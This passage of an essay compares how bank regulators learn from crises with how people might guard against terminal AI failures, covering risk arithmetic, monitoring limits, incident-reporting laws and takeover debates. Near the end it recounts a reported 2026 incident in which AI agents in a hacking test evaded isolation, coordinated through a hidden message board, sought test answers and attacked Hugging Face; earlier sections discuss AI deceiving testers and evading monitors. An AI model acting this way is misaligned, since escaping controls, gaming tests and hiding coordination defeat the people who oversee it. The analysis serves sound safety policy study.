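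| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Incentives | The American offshore regulator linked officials' pay to how fast they issued drilling permits |
| Organisation and complexity | New Zealand had two mining inspectors for the whole country |
| Weak regulatory methods | American rules did not cover the deep-water techniques that drillers were using |
| Misunderstanding the problem | Banks and regulators wrongly assumed they knew how markets would react under stress |
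| Poor communication | Official building guidance aimed to "minimise compliance costs" without making clear which costs |
| Misplaced trust | Regulators accepted what companies told them with too few questions |

All six have close parallels in the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, nine years after Black wrote. That is encouraging in one way, because a bank supervisor could learn a good deal from a mining disaster without waiting for a bank to fail. After the Macondo blowout, the United States adopted an approach that Britain and Norway already used, requiring each operator to show the regulator that its own safety system works.

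Discouragingly, the causes of crises kept recurring even after inquiries had described them. In 2023, the Federal Reserve's reviewers acknowledged that many of their findings echoed earlier reviews of its supervision.

The Pike River mine explosion shows how a lesson can be lost after people have learned it. New Zealand's older mining law contained detailed safety rules that came from earlier fatal accidents. Reformers replaced them with general duties to run a safe workplace, copying the British approach but leaving out much of the supporting guidance. The commission that investigated the explosion concluded that the new law had removed rules "based on many years of hard-won experience". People had forgotten the reasons for the old rules, though nobody had decided that gas explosions were no longer a danger.

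Black's cases also suggest that regulators who focus on small, frequent failures can overlook rare, large ones. The FSA's board concentrated on the mis-selling of financial products, which was happening all the time, and neglected the remote chance that a big bank would collapse. The Buncefield investigators warned that focusing on everyday workplace accidents can distract from the risk of major explosions. An AI regulator who focuses on counting chatbot complaints could make the same mistake.

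These five cases can't show how often the six causes lead to disaster. Black picked regimes that had failed, and many that haven't probably also have odd incentives, overstretched inspectors and confusing guidance. Categories this broad will also fit almost any large organisation after something has gone wrong. The examples are more useful than the count, because each gives a regulator something specific to look for.

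### Do banks learn from their own crises?

Inquiries mostly inform regulators and lawmakers. Banks might learn more directly from a crisis, since a bank that has nearly failed has a strong reason to change. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, tested this on the crises of 1998 and 2007–08. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, markets fell around the world, and the shares of Citigroup and Chase Manhattan lost about half their value within two months. People at the time called it the worst financial crisis in fifty years, a description later applied to the crisis of 2007–08.

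The NBER's *Bank Performance in 1998 Explains Performance during the Recent Crisis* (2011) compared two hypotheses. If banks learn from bad experiences, the ones that suffered most in 1998 should have become more careful and done relatively well in the next crisis. If a bank's weakness comes from a way of doing business that it doesn't change, the same banks should have suffered again. The study measured suffering by the fall in each firm's share price, using 347 American banks and other financial firms that existed in both 1998 and 2006.

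Banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again in the next one. Each extra percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998 was associated with a return 0.66 points a year lower between July 2007 and December 2008. A bank whose shares fell 50% in the first crisis would therefore typically do about 13 points a year worse in the second than one whose shares fell 30%. About 7.5% of the sample failed in the second crisis. A bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation lower had a failure risk about 5 percentage points higher, an increase of two-thirds. A bank's 1998 return predicted its losses in the second crisis about as well as its leverage just before that crisis did.

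Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested whether stubborn chief executives explained the pattern, but found that it did not depend on the same one being in charge during both crises. They also found no support for the idea that banks which recovered quickly after 1998 had seen no need to change. The banks that did badly in both crises had borrowed more, relied more on short-term funding and grown faster beforehand.

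Bankers believed they had learned from 1998. "We learned a ton in '98", the chief executive of Lehman Brothers said in March 2008, six months before Lehman went bankrupt. But one Goldman Sachs executive, remembering 1998, got the firm to borrow for longer periods from 2004. A senior executive at Credit Suisse told one of the researchers that the bank came through 2008 fairly well because of what it learned from its difficulties in 1998, though in 2023 it had to sell itself to UBS in a weekend.

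The study is strong evidence that the worst-hit banks did not catch up with the others, but weaker evidence that banks learned nothing. If every bank had become equally more careful after 1998, the weakest would still have been the weakest in 2007, and the correlation would look the same. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also suggest that the banks may have bought assets they sincerely thought were safer, which then did unexpectedly badly. They give this explanation limited weight because the banks' borrowing and growth, which don't depend on a guess about the future, were still risky.

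Christa Bouwman and Ulrike Malmendier found more learning in 2015, when they studied whether the conditions a bank has lived through affect how it behaves later. Banks that had survived hard times remained more cautious, holding more capital and taking less risk. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a bank may become more careful than it used to be and still be more reckless than other banks. Part of the caution may also be due to selection, because reckless banks are more likely to fail in a bad decade, and the survivors may include many that were careful all along.

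The two results suggest that a bank that survives a crisis may learn from it and change its habits somewhat, but not reliably enough to fix the weakness that made the crisis so damaging.

### Why rules tighten and loosen

Regulators gradually forget crises too, and political scientists and lawyers have tried to explain why. In 2018 Jihad Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, examined ten famous financial booms and busts going back to the eighteenth century. He found that governments tended to relax regulation and supervision during the boom, which fed it. They tended to tighten them after the crash, but the new rules did not always last through the next boom.

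John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argued in 2012 that the lessons of a crisis fade because banks stay focused on regulation longer than the public does. Millions of savers each have a little to gain from strict rules and are hard to organise, while the few banks have a great deal at stake and lobby constantly. A crash briefly makes the public angry enough for politicians to defeat the banks, but then people lose interest. On this view, reformers should pass what they can while the anger lasts, even if the law is imperfect.

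Roberta Romano of Yale draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that lawmakers in a crisis know least about what went wrong and are under the most pressure to act, so they adopt proposals that already existed. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Existing research gave little support to several of its requirements. Since such laws are hard to repeal, Romano wants them to expire unless lawmakers review and renew them. Coffee objects that the review would happen when only the banks were still paying attention.

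The law that followed the Pecora hearings gives Romano some support. It separated ordinary banks from securities dealing, partly because of stories like that of the Peruvian bonds. In 1994 the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan compared securities that banks' affiliates had sold before the ban with similar ones from independent investment houses, and found that the banks' securities had defaulted less often. Pecora's stories were true, but apparently not typical. Congress dropped much of the separation in 1999. Loosening a rule can be a way of learning or of forgetting, depending on whether those who remove it check what it was protecting against.

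The American loosening of 2018 is a mixed case. Dodd-Frank had applied stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, urged a Senate committee in 2015 to raise that threshold. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. The stated aim was to fit the rules to each bank's risks. That is sensible in principle, since a lender with $60 billion in assets does not threaten the world economy. But size proved a poor guide to danger. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had $212 billion in assets when it failed, below the new threshold, and the authorities still considered its failure a systemic risk.

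Regulators loosened the rules again after the bank failures of 2023. Bowman (2026) defended the latest changes to Congress in June. By then, regulators had relaxed a leverage limit for the largest banks, lowered the simple capital ratio for small banks from 9% to 8%, and proposed new capital rules and more objective supervisory ratings. In September, as a new law required, they raised the asset limit for banks that can go 18 months between examinations from $3 billion to $6 billion.

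Bowman's first reason is competition. Nonbank lenders face lighter rules and have been taking business from banks, whose share of new mortgages fell from about 60% in 2008 to around 35% in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Bowman Says Banks Need ‘Flexibility’ to Compete With Non-Banks* (2026) reports the same argument from a Senate hearing in February. This is a serious concern because a strict rule that pushes risky loans out of banks may only move the danger to where supervisors can't see it. But the argument also supports regulating the other lenders, and it would apply in any boom, regardless of what the last crisis had taught.

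Her second reason does come from Silicon Valley Bank. Supervisors had dozens of open findings against the bank, and Bowman concludes in a speech published by the Federal Reserve that "more findings do not equal better supervision". Her staff went through the open findings at all banks, and many were about paperwork. She wants examiners to concentrate on the few risks that could cause a bank to fail. The 2023 reviewers concluded from the same Silicon Valley Bank findings that supervisors should have acted on them sooner. Both lessons are reasonable, and a supervisor could follow both.

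The case for more objective ratings is weaker on this evidence. Supervisors used a standard measure of stable deposits that made Silicon Valley Bank look safe because it ignored that most of those deposits were uninsured and belonged to similar companies. Their personal judgement was no better, since they rated the bank's management as satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 while repeatedly noting its weaknesses. The failure gives even less support for the staff cuts. The 2023 reviewers thought it may have mattered that the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, and the present cut is about ten times as large as that one.

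### What repeated survival has bought

Some corrections have lasted. Deposit insurance dates from the 1933 law and has remained through every later wave of deregulation. Banks still have much more capital than before 2008, even after recent changes. Others did not last as long. Congress kept the separation of banking from securities dealing for 66 years, but kept Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold for only eight. Regulators were easing rules again within about two years of the 2023 failures.

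Reforms tend to last longest when people would notice their removal. If a government abolished deposit insurance, millions of depositors would complain immediately. But when an examiner stops pressing a profitable, fast-growing bank about its weak controls, the bank welcomes the change and hardly anyone else outside the regulator notices.

Bank regulation can tolerate this forgetfulness because a new failure eventually brings attention back to the subject, and the system has so far been able to absorb the losses. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank renewed attention to uninsured deposits, and other banks covered the bill in quarterly instalments, the last due in March 2026. If an AI failure could be terminal, regulators would have to keep their precautions in place through years without a disaster, while companies complained about the cost. Bank regulators have often failed to do that, despite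 their experience of disasters.

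## What changes when a failure cannot be undone

Bank regulators who forget the lessons of one crisis can relearn them from the next. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that after some disasters there would be no later chance to apply the lessons. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it can achieve. This is close to a terminal failure, but it also covers futures in which people live comfortably yet fall far short of their potential.

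Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A worldwide recession affects everyone, but people recover from it. Even the world wars and the Black Death left enough survivors to rebuild. Disasters like these have happened many times, so societies have learned by trial and error how to limit the damage. Bostrom considers trial and error unworkable for existential risks, where "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". He wants people to foresee the danger and pay for prevention without a past disaster as evidence that it is needed.

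Bostrom (2013) points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, on many theories of value, even a small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous amount. That could justify heavy spending on precautions that later prove unnecessary. The difficulty is that almost any restriction seems minor compared with the end of humanity.

### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), defended the approach that Bostrom later ruled out. He compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape. He accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, but thought resilience was usually better. He opposed "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new until they can show it is safe.

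Demanding safety in advance can make people less safe. If people may act only after proving that nothing will go wrong, they can hardly act at all, and old hazards remain even when a new product might have reduced them. Another of Wildavsky's examples, described on the website Contemporary Thinkers, is that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead manufacturers to switch to a substitute they know much less about. He also thought that wealth protects people. A review published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, summarises his evidence that people in rich societies live longer and suffer fewer injuries at work. If he is right, a rule that slows economic growth may lead to deaths that nobody connects with it.

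The sociologist James Short (1990) sets out the reasoning in more detail in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* and finds some of its assumptions questionable or even dangerous. The central idea is Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice", that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. If a government protects the parts from every danger, the system loses its ability to adapt to new dangers. Wildavsky used the rule to argue against state rescues of large firms. British bank regulators follow a similar rule when they let individual banks fail as long as the financial system survives.

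The rule of sacrifice, which gives up parts of a society for the sake of the whole, works only if errors are survivable, so failures must stay small and separate. Wildavsky recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses", and he noted that backups help only if they don't fail along with what they back up. Nagaraj and Lee show how AI agents could fail together. When many agents run on the same underlying model, one flaw or attack can affect all of them at once, and adding more agents doesn't spread the risk.

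In March 1979, a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Four days later, on 1 April, Wildavsky (1979) denied in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that the accident refuted his claim that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". The accident ruined the reactor but released little radiation, and the industry had decades afterwards to improve its training and equipment. It supports his case for learning from errors, but only for errors that people survive.

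According to Short, Wildavsky's choice of strategy depends on two things:

| | People know what to do about the danger | People don't know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| They can predict the danger | Anticipation | Mostly resilience |
| They can't predict the danger | Mostly resilience | Resilience |

The table doesn't consider whether anyone would survive the danger. Taken literally, it would have people rely on resilience for the dangers they understand least, including any that would kill everyone. This makes some sense, because it is hard to prevent what you can't foresee. But resilience doesn't help after a terminal failure, so people can only choose whether to run the trial at all when they can neither predict nor survive the danger.

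Wildavsky had recognised this exception ten years before the book. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) describe a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. They write that people would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. So Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree more about how often such situations arise than about what to do in them. A defender of Wildavsky can add that if the smallest chance of irreversible disaster outweighs everything else, anyone can block any invention by imagining such a disaster.

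His main evidence that the situation is rare is that society has become safer even though people keep introducing new hazards. Short replies that governments deserve part of the credit, because they monitored public health and acted on what they found. Short also worries that damage to the natural environment may be nearing the point where it can't recover. The record contains only trials that society survived, so it is weaker evidence about trials that society wouldn't survive.

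### A small risk taken many times

A risk can be small enough to accept once and still be too large to accept every year. Basel II allows a 0.1% chance each year that a bank's losses exceed its capital. Suppose that each of five frontier developers had the same yearly chance of causing a terminal failure. The 0.1% is a banking standard used here for comparison, and nobody has measured the real figure for AI. Getting through 30 years would mean avoiding failure 150 times, once for each developer in each year:

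Chance of a terminal failure = 1 − 0.999^(5 × 30) = 13.9%

The total grows with both the number of developers and the number of years:

| Developers | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 13.9% | 39% |
| 20 | 18% | 45% | 86% |

If 4,000 banks each had the same one-in-1,000 chance of failing each year, about 120 would fail in 30 years, and the surviving banks could absorb those failures if they were spread out. When a single failure would be terminal, the relevant risk is the chance of having any failure at all. To keep that chance below 1% over 30 years, each of the five developers would have to keep its yearly risk below about one in 15,000, and a short record of safe operation could not confirm that it had done so.

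The calculation unrealistically assumes that the developers' risks are independent of one another and don't change from year to year. Developers copy one another's methods, so a flaw in one company's model may also be in its rivals' models. Such shared weaknesses are a great danger in banking, but here they would lower the total risk. If all five developers could fail only in the same years, the 30-year risk would be 3.0%, the same as for one developer. But copying a dangerous method may raise every company's own annual risk above 0.1%.

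The assumption about years matters too, as one of Bostrom's examples shows. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk because people at the time had some reason for doubt. Once the first bomb had left the atmosphere intact, exploding another like it carried almost none of that risk, so the risk didn't build up with repeated tests. Accidental nuclear war is different, because every year brings new chances of a false alarm.

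AI probably involves both kinds of risk. If we are unsure about a fixed fact, such as whether a certain training method is safe, surviving the first trial may remove most of the doubt. But developers keep building more capable systems, and evidence that last year's system was safe may not apply to this year's.

Any constant risk becomes a near-certainty over enough time, but a falling risk need not. If each developer's risk started at 0.1% and halved every five years, the total risk would be about 3.7% after 30 years and would never reach 4%. But if the failure is terminal, the improvement would have to come from something other than earlier failures of the same kind.

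If one of the five developers eliminated its own risk entirely, the 30-year total would fall only from 13.9% to 11.3%. That company would bear the whole cost, while nearly all of the benefit would go to other people. Bostrom calls reductions in existential risk global public goods for this reason, and warns that markets may supply too few of them. Similarly, in Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyberattacks, firms whose failures can spread to one another spend too little on prevention when each decides for itself.

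### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Computer scientists face the same difficulty when they design programs that learn by acting. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates it with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner must choose between two actions, one of which leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever. The learner does not know which is which and can find out only by trying one, after which it cannot go back.

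Suppose Heaven gives one point per turn, Hell gives none, and the game lasts 1,000 turns. Computer scientists often judge a learner by its regret, the difference between what it scored and what it could have scored by choosing well. A learner that picks at random has a 50% chance of ending up in Hell, so its average regret is 500 points. No other rule can guarantee a lower average. For example, a rule that favours the left-hand action does worse than a coin toss in the equally possible game where Hell is on the left.

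Playing for longer doesn't help. Over a million turns, the average regret from a coin toss is 500,000 points, which is still half a point per turn. A learning method is normally considered good if its regret per turn shrinks towards zero as it gains experience, but no method is guaranteed to achieve that here.

The problem would be trivial if the learner could go back to the start, because it could try each action once, lose a single point, and choose Heaven for the rest of the game. Plaut and colleagues write that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. Some researchers build this survival assumption into their mathematics by resetting the learner to its starting point every so often, and others by studying only worlds in which the learner can get from any situation to any other.

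A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to judge the learner only from its current state. After it enters Hell, every action is equally bad, so whatever it does next counts as the best available choice, and it can get a perfect score despite having ruined everything. Bank regulation could make the same mistake if officials judged themselves only by how well they managed a crisis, and not by whether they could have avoided it.

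Some researchers allow for permanent errors but give the learner knowledge in advance, such as a list of fatal actions or a way of behaving known to be safe. Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor for help.

Plaut and colleagues explain that an untried action might lead to disaster, so the learner can't risk it, but it might also lead to paradise, so the learner can't ignore it. The problem therefore doesn't favour caution over boldness. Bostrom concentrates on the possible disaster and Wildavsky on the possible paradise, and with no other information, neither can show that the other is wrong.

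People usually do have other information. The physicists of 1945 could work out, without exploding a bomb, whether one would set fire to the atmosphere, and AI developers can study small systems before building large ones. So "Heaven or Hell" shows that a learner who starts with no knowledge can't have a guarantee, but it doesn't show that people can never learn about fatal dangers. Plaut and colleagues also use "catastrophe" for any error that can't be repaired, including a car crash, which may be fatal for the people in the car but can still be studied by engineers who learn from it.

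### Can detection and response replace prevention?

A company might allow a risky action and plan to catch or reverse any mistake. Nagaraj and Lee prove two results about the limits of this approach when some harm is irreversible.

Their Theorem 1.6 concerns a company that runs an AI agent and sets a limit on its worst losses. The measure is expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1% of customer sessions. The company can use three safeguards:

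- Review, which detects harmful actions and blocks them.
- Reversal, which undoes actions or limits how far their effects spread.
- Prevention, which makes an action impossible, for instance by never giving the agent permission to send payments.

Review and reversal can reduce ordinary losses almost to zero. By assumption, they have no effect on irreversible losses. The expected shortfall therefore can't fall below this floor:

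Floor = smallest irreversible loss × (chance of such a loss per session ÷ 1%)

The fraction in brackets can't exceed 1. In the example, irreversible losses occur in about 0.59% of sessions, and the smallest is $50,000. Those sessions all fall within the worst 1%, so they make up about 59% of it. Even if every other loss were zero, the average over the worst 1% would be at least $29,708. Many of the simulated irreversible losses are far above $50,000, which raises this minimum to $147,979. The company's limit is $2,500, so no amount of review and reversal can meet it. The cheapest design that meets the limit uses prevention to remove about 99% of the irreversible risk, although prevention costs more per unit than the other safeguards.

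Value-at-risk, the usual measure for banks' trading losses, could hide this problem. At the 99% level, it does not measure how bad the worst 1% of outcomes are, so it can completely miss an event with a 0.59% chance. In the simulation, enough review and reversal bring the value-at-risk below the company's limit, while the expected shortfall stays far above it.

Theorem 1.6 depends mainly on its assumption about review. A manager who has to approve every large payment can stop an irreversible one, and nothing about AI agents rules that out. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks the irreversible action some of the time, the floor falls in proportion. With their numbers, review would have to stop about 98.3% of these actions to bring the figure down from $147,979 to $2,500, and that would leave no room for other losses. This standard is demanding but not impossible to meet. They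 accept that the theorem depends on how a particular system is built and doesn't apply universally.

Corollary 4.13 is about responding while an agent is running. Nagaraj and Lee treat the catastrophe as an event that arrives at random, like a radioactive decay. Its hazard is the average rate at which it arrives, and the chance that it happens within a given time is:

Chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−hazard × time)

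They prove that this chance is the same for every policy of monitoring and intervention. The five imaginary developers have a combined hazard of about 0.5% a year, which again gives 13.9% over 30 years. Under the corollary's assumptions, doubling the number of monitors, having them check more often or giving them more power to intervene would leave the chance at 13.9%. Halving the hazard by removing dangerous abilities from the systems would cut the chance to 7.2%.

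Nagaraj and Lee find that monitoring can be decisive against harm that builds up gradually, if it is fast enough. In one example, a trading agent starts building an unsafe position that will reach its limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second needs about 3.5 seconds on average to gather enough evidence that something is wrong, which leaves time to step in. By the same calculation, a monitor that checks every 30 seconds would need more than 17 minutes. But a single oversized order executes at once, before anyone can interrupt it, so trading firms block such orders before the agent can send them.

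The corollary assumes that the catastrophic action takes no time and that monitoring doesn't affect the hazard. It follows almost immediately that monitoring can't change the probability of catastrophe, but the assumptions may not hold. If a payment takes a day to become final, a monitor has a day to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee agree, but they count the delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. That definition is reasonable, but it understates the value of monitoring, because a one-day delay achieves nothing unless somebody is watching during that day.

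Monitoring can also lower the hazard over a longer period. If staff see an agent attempt a forbidden transfer, they can remove its access to the payment system within a day. The corollary doesn't cover this because it holds the agent's abilities fixed.

Monitors can miss problems even when there is time to respond. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors count how many files it deletes but not which ones. If it starts deleting important files at its usual rate, these monitors won't detect the change, however many there are. Monitors that read the same activity log also tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance of each monitor's error is shared with the others, five monitors reduce the variance of the combined error by 40%, and even an unlimited number can't reduce it by more than 50%. Adding a different kind of monitor can therefore help more than adding several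 copies of an existing one.

All the numbers in the two results are illustrative, and the harms are irreversible rather than terminal. Part of the reasoning still applies to terminal failures, because reversal would be useless by definition and detection would help only if it came in time. The remedy is harder to apply, because prevention in the model means removing a known action, such as sending a payment, and nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could cause a terminal failure. Bostrom's own list of sudden extinction risks includes "something unforeseen", and Wildavsky's doubts about anticipation apply fully to that item.

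### Could an AI failure be terminal?

Bostrom's list also included a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example assumes that intelligence would give the machine the power to do this, which is one of the disputed points.

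Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a modern version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't be sure what aims a system ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to have aims nobody intended, and to take the resources people need to live because it can use those resources for something else. They emphasize the moment when a system first becomes strong enough to take over. Developers can keep correcting their mistakes until then, but afterwards their safety methods have to work the first time, even though they could test those methods only on weaker systems.

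Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt even very capable tools. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that an intelligent system is dangerous on a large scale only if it controls something important. Companies will usually want to see it work reliably on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones, so a system that followed instructions as absurdly as Bostrom's calculator would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Like Wildavsky, they recommend resilience, and they consider estimates of the probability of extinction too unreliable to guide policy.

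Much of the disagreement is about whether a dangerous system would show that it was dangerous while the stakes were still low. If it would, developers can learn from small failures and the learning assumption holds. But if a system can recognise a test and behave well until it has enough power, its good record on minor tasks is misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and point to safeguards from other fields, such as strict limits on access. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently intelligent system would get around such safeguards.

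They also disagree about how quickly AI could gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on how much control people give AI and how carefully they do it, so fast progress in AI's abilities doesn't settle the disagreement. Evidence that companies were giving AI systems important responsibilities without much testing would weaken that case more than a new record on a difficult exam would.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one. In the second, AI contributes to many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and the loss of public trust. These gradually weaken the institutions people rely on, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Bostrom also had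 a category for gradual decline, called "whimpers", but he meant an advanced future civilisation that slowly and irrevocably loses what people value.

If Kasirzadeh is right, the survival assumption could hold after every incident and still fail in the end. People would still be able to investigate and repair after each harm, so they would have many chances to learn. But regulators who looked at one incident at a time might never find one serious enough to justify a major change. Corollary 4.13 rests on the assumption that the catastrophe happens in an instant, which wouldn't fit this case either. Monitoring could help a great deal, as long as somebody tracked the total damage and had the power to act on it.

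A regulator can use the arithmetic without settling the dispute. Someone who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that an AI failure could be terminal would reduce the 13.9% for the five imaginary developers to about 1.4%. That is still a serious risk to everyone alive, but whether it justifies a precaution depends on how much that precaution would sacrifice. Taking away an agent's permission to make irreversible payments sacrifices little if the fear is mistaken. An international halt to the development of superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, would sacrifice far more if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, so it needs a much stronger case.

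## Learning without the worst failure

If an AI failure could be terminal, people would have to learn to prevent it without ever having seen one. They could still learn from near-misses, smaller failures, simulations and anyone who already understands the danger.

A near-miss is an event that could have ended much worse than it did. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Luckily the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes they worked out what was wrong and shut another valve. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could be far worse, but the company didn't pass the warning on to other plants in time. In March 1979 a similar valve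 stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

### From near-misses to a yearly risk

American nuclear regulators now study such events routinely and call them precursors. For each one they estimate how likely it was to end in damage to the core, given what had already gone wrong. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. Adding up a year's events gives an estimate of the yearly risk. If all the events are equally dangerous, the sum is simple:

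Yearly risk ≈ near-misses per year × chance that a near-miss becomes the full event

With 20 near-misses a year and a chance of 1 in 1,000 each, the risk is about 2% a year. The answer depends just as much on the second number as on the first:

| Chance that a near-miss becomes the full event | Yearly risk with 20 near-misses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
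| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% |

Nuclear engineers can estimate the second number because they know which safeguards were left and how often each one fails. Suppose that after a valve sticks, the core melts only if the operators miss the problem (1 in 50) and a backup pump fails (1 in 20). If the two failures are independent, the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 1,000. Engineers can calculate this without observing a meltdown because pumps fail often enough to count.

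For AI, incident reports could supply the rate of near-misses, but nobody has observed how often a near-miss becomes a terminal failure, because none ever has. That record is weak evidence of safety. If there were 20 near-misses a year for five years and no terminal failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance per near-miss would be about 3%, which allows a yearly risk of up to 45%. Five years without a terminal failure would give the same yearly bound even if nobody had counted the near-misses. To estimate the risk better, investigators have to find out what stopped each event from getting worse and how reliable that safeguard is.

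The first number can mislead too. If reports double from 20 to 40 a year, the danger may have doubled, or people may be reporting it twice as often.

### What AI companies have to report

Several governments now require reports of AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares three of these laws.

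| Law | Deadline | Main events that developers must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model |
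| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Largely the same events as in California |

The Californian deadlines come from a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), and the New York deadline from Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which calls the deadline one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

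These laws mostly apply after somebody has been hurt. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes harm. An AI near miss comparable to Davis-Besse would usually go unreported. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. But the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that such deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

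California does collect some earlier information. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that this could become a formality unless officials analyse the summaries and share what they learn. The office also has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, so officials who spotted a danger might not be able to do much about it.

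Sharing warnings matters because the people who most need them often work for another company. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew misunderstood the same approach and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that collects pilots' reports and publishes the lessons without names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an accidental violation.

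AI incident reports are confidential as well, but it is less clear that anyone will pass on the lessons. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, as Bot Mutiny and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* point out. Starting in 2027, California will publish an anonymised summary each year, but an annual summary would probably have come too late to warn the TWA crew. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

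### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. They were supposed to be cut off from the internet and mostly from one another, but they got around both restrictions and went looking for the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and 700 joined the attack.

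OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a near-miss that the company almost caught earlier. The agents first messaged each other on 12 May, and one internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI's security staff opened an investigation. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' message board, but the leaders handling the problem didn't know what the board was for. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI did not uncover the attack until a security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

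OpenAI investigated with the help of outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, wrote a separate report on the models' behaviour. Mission Local notes that the two organisations looked at only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report therefore leaves out much of what a bank inquiry would focus on. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

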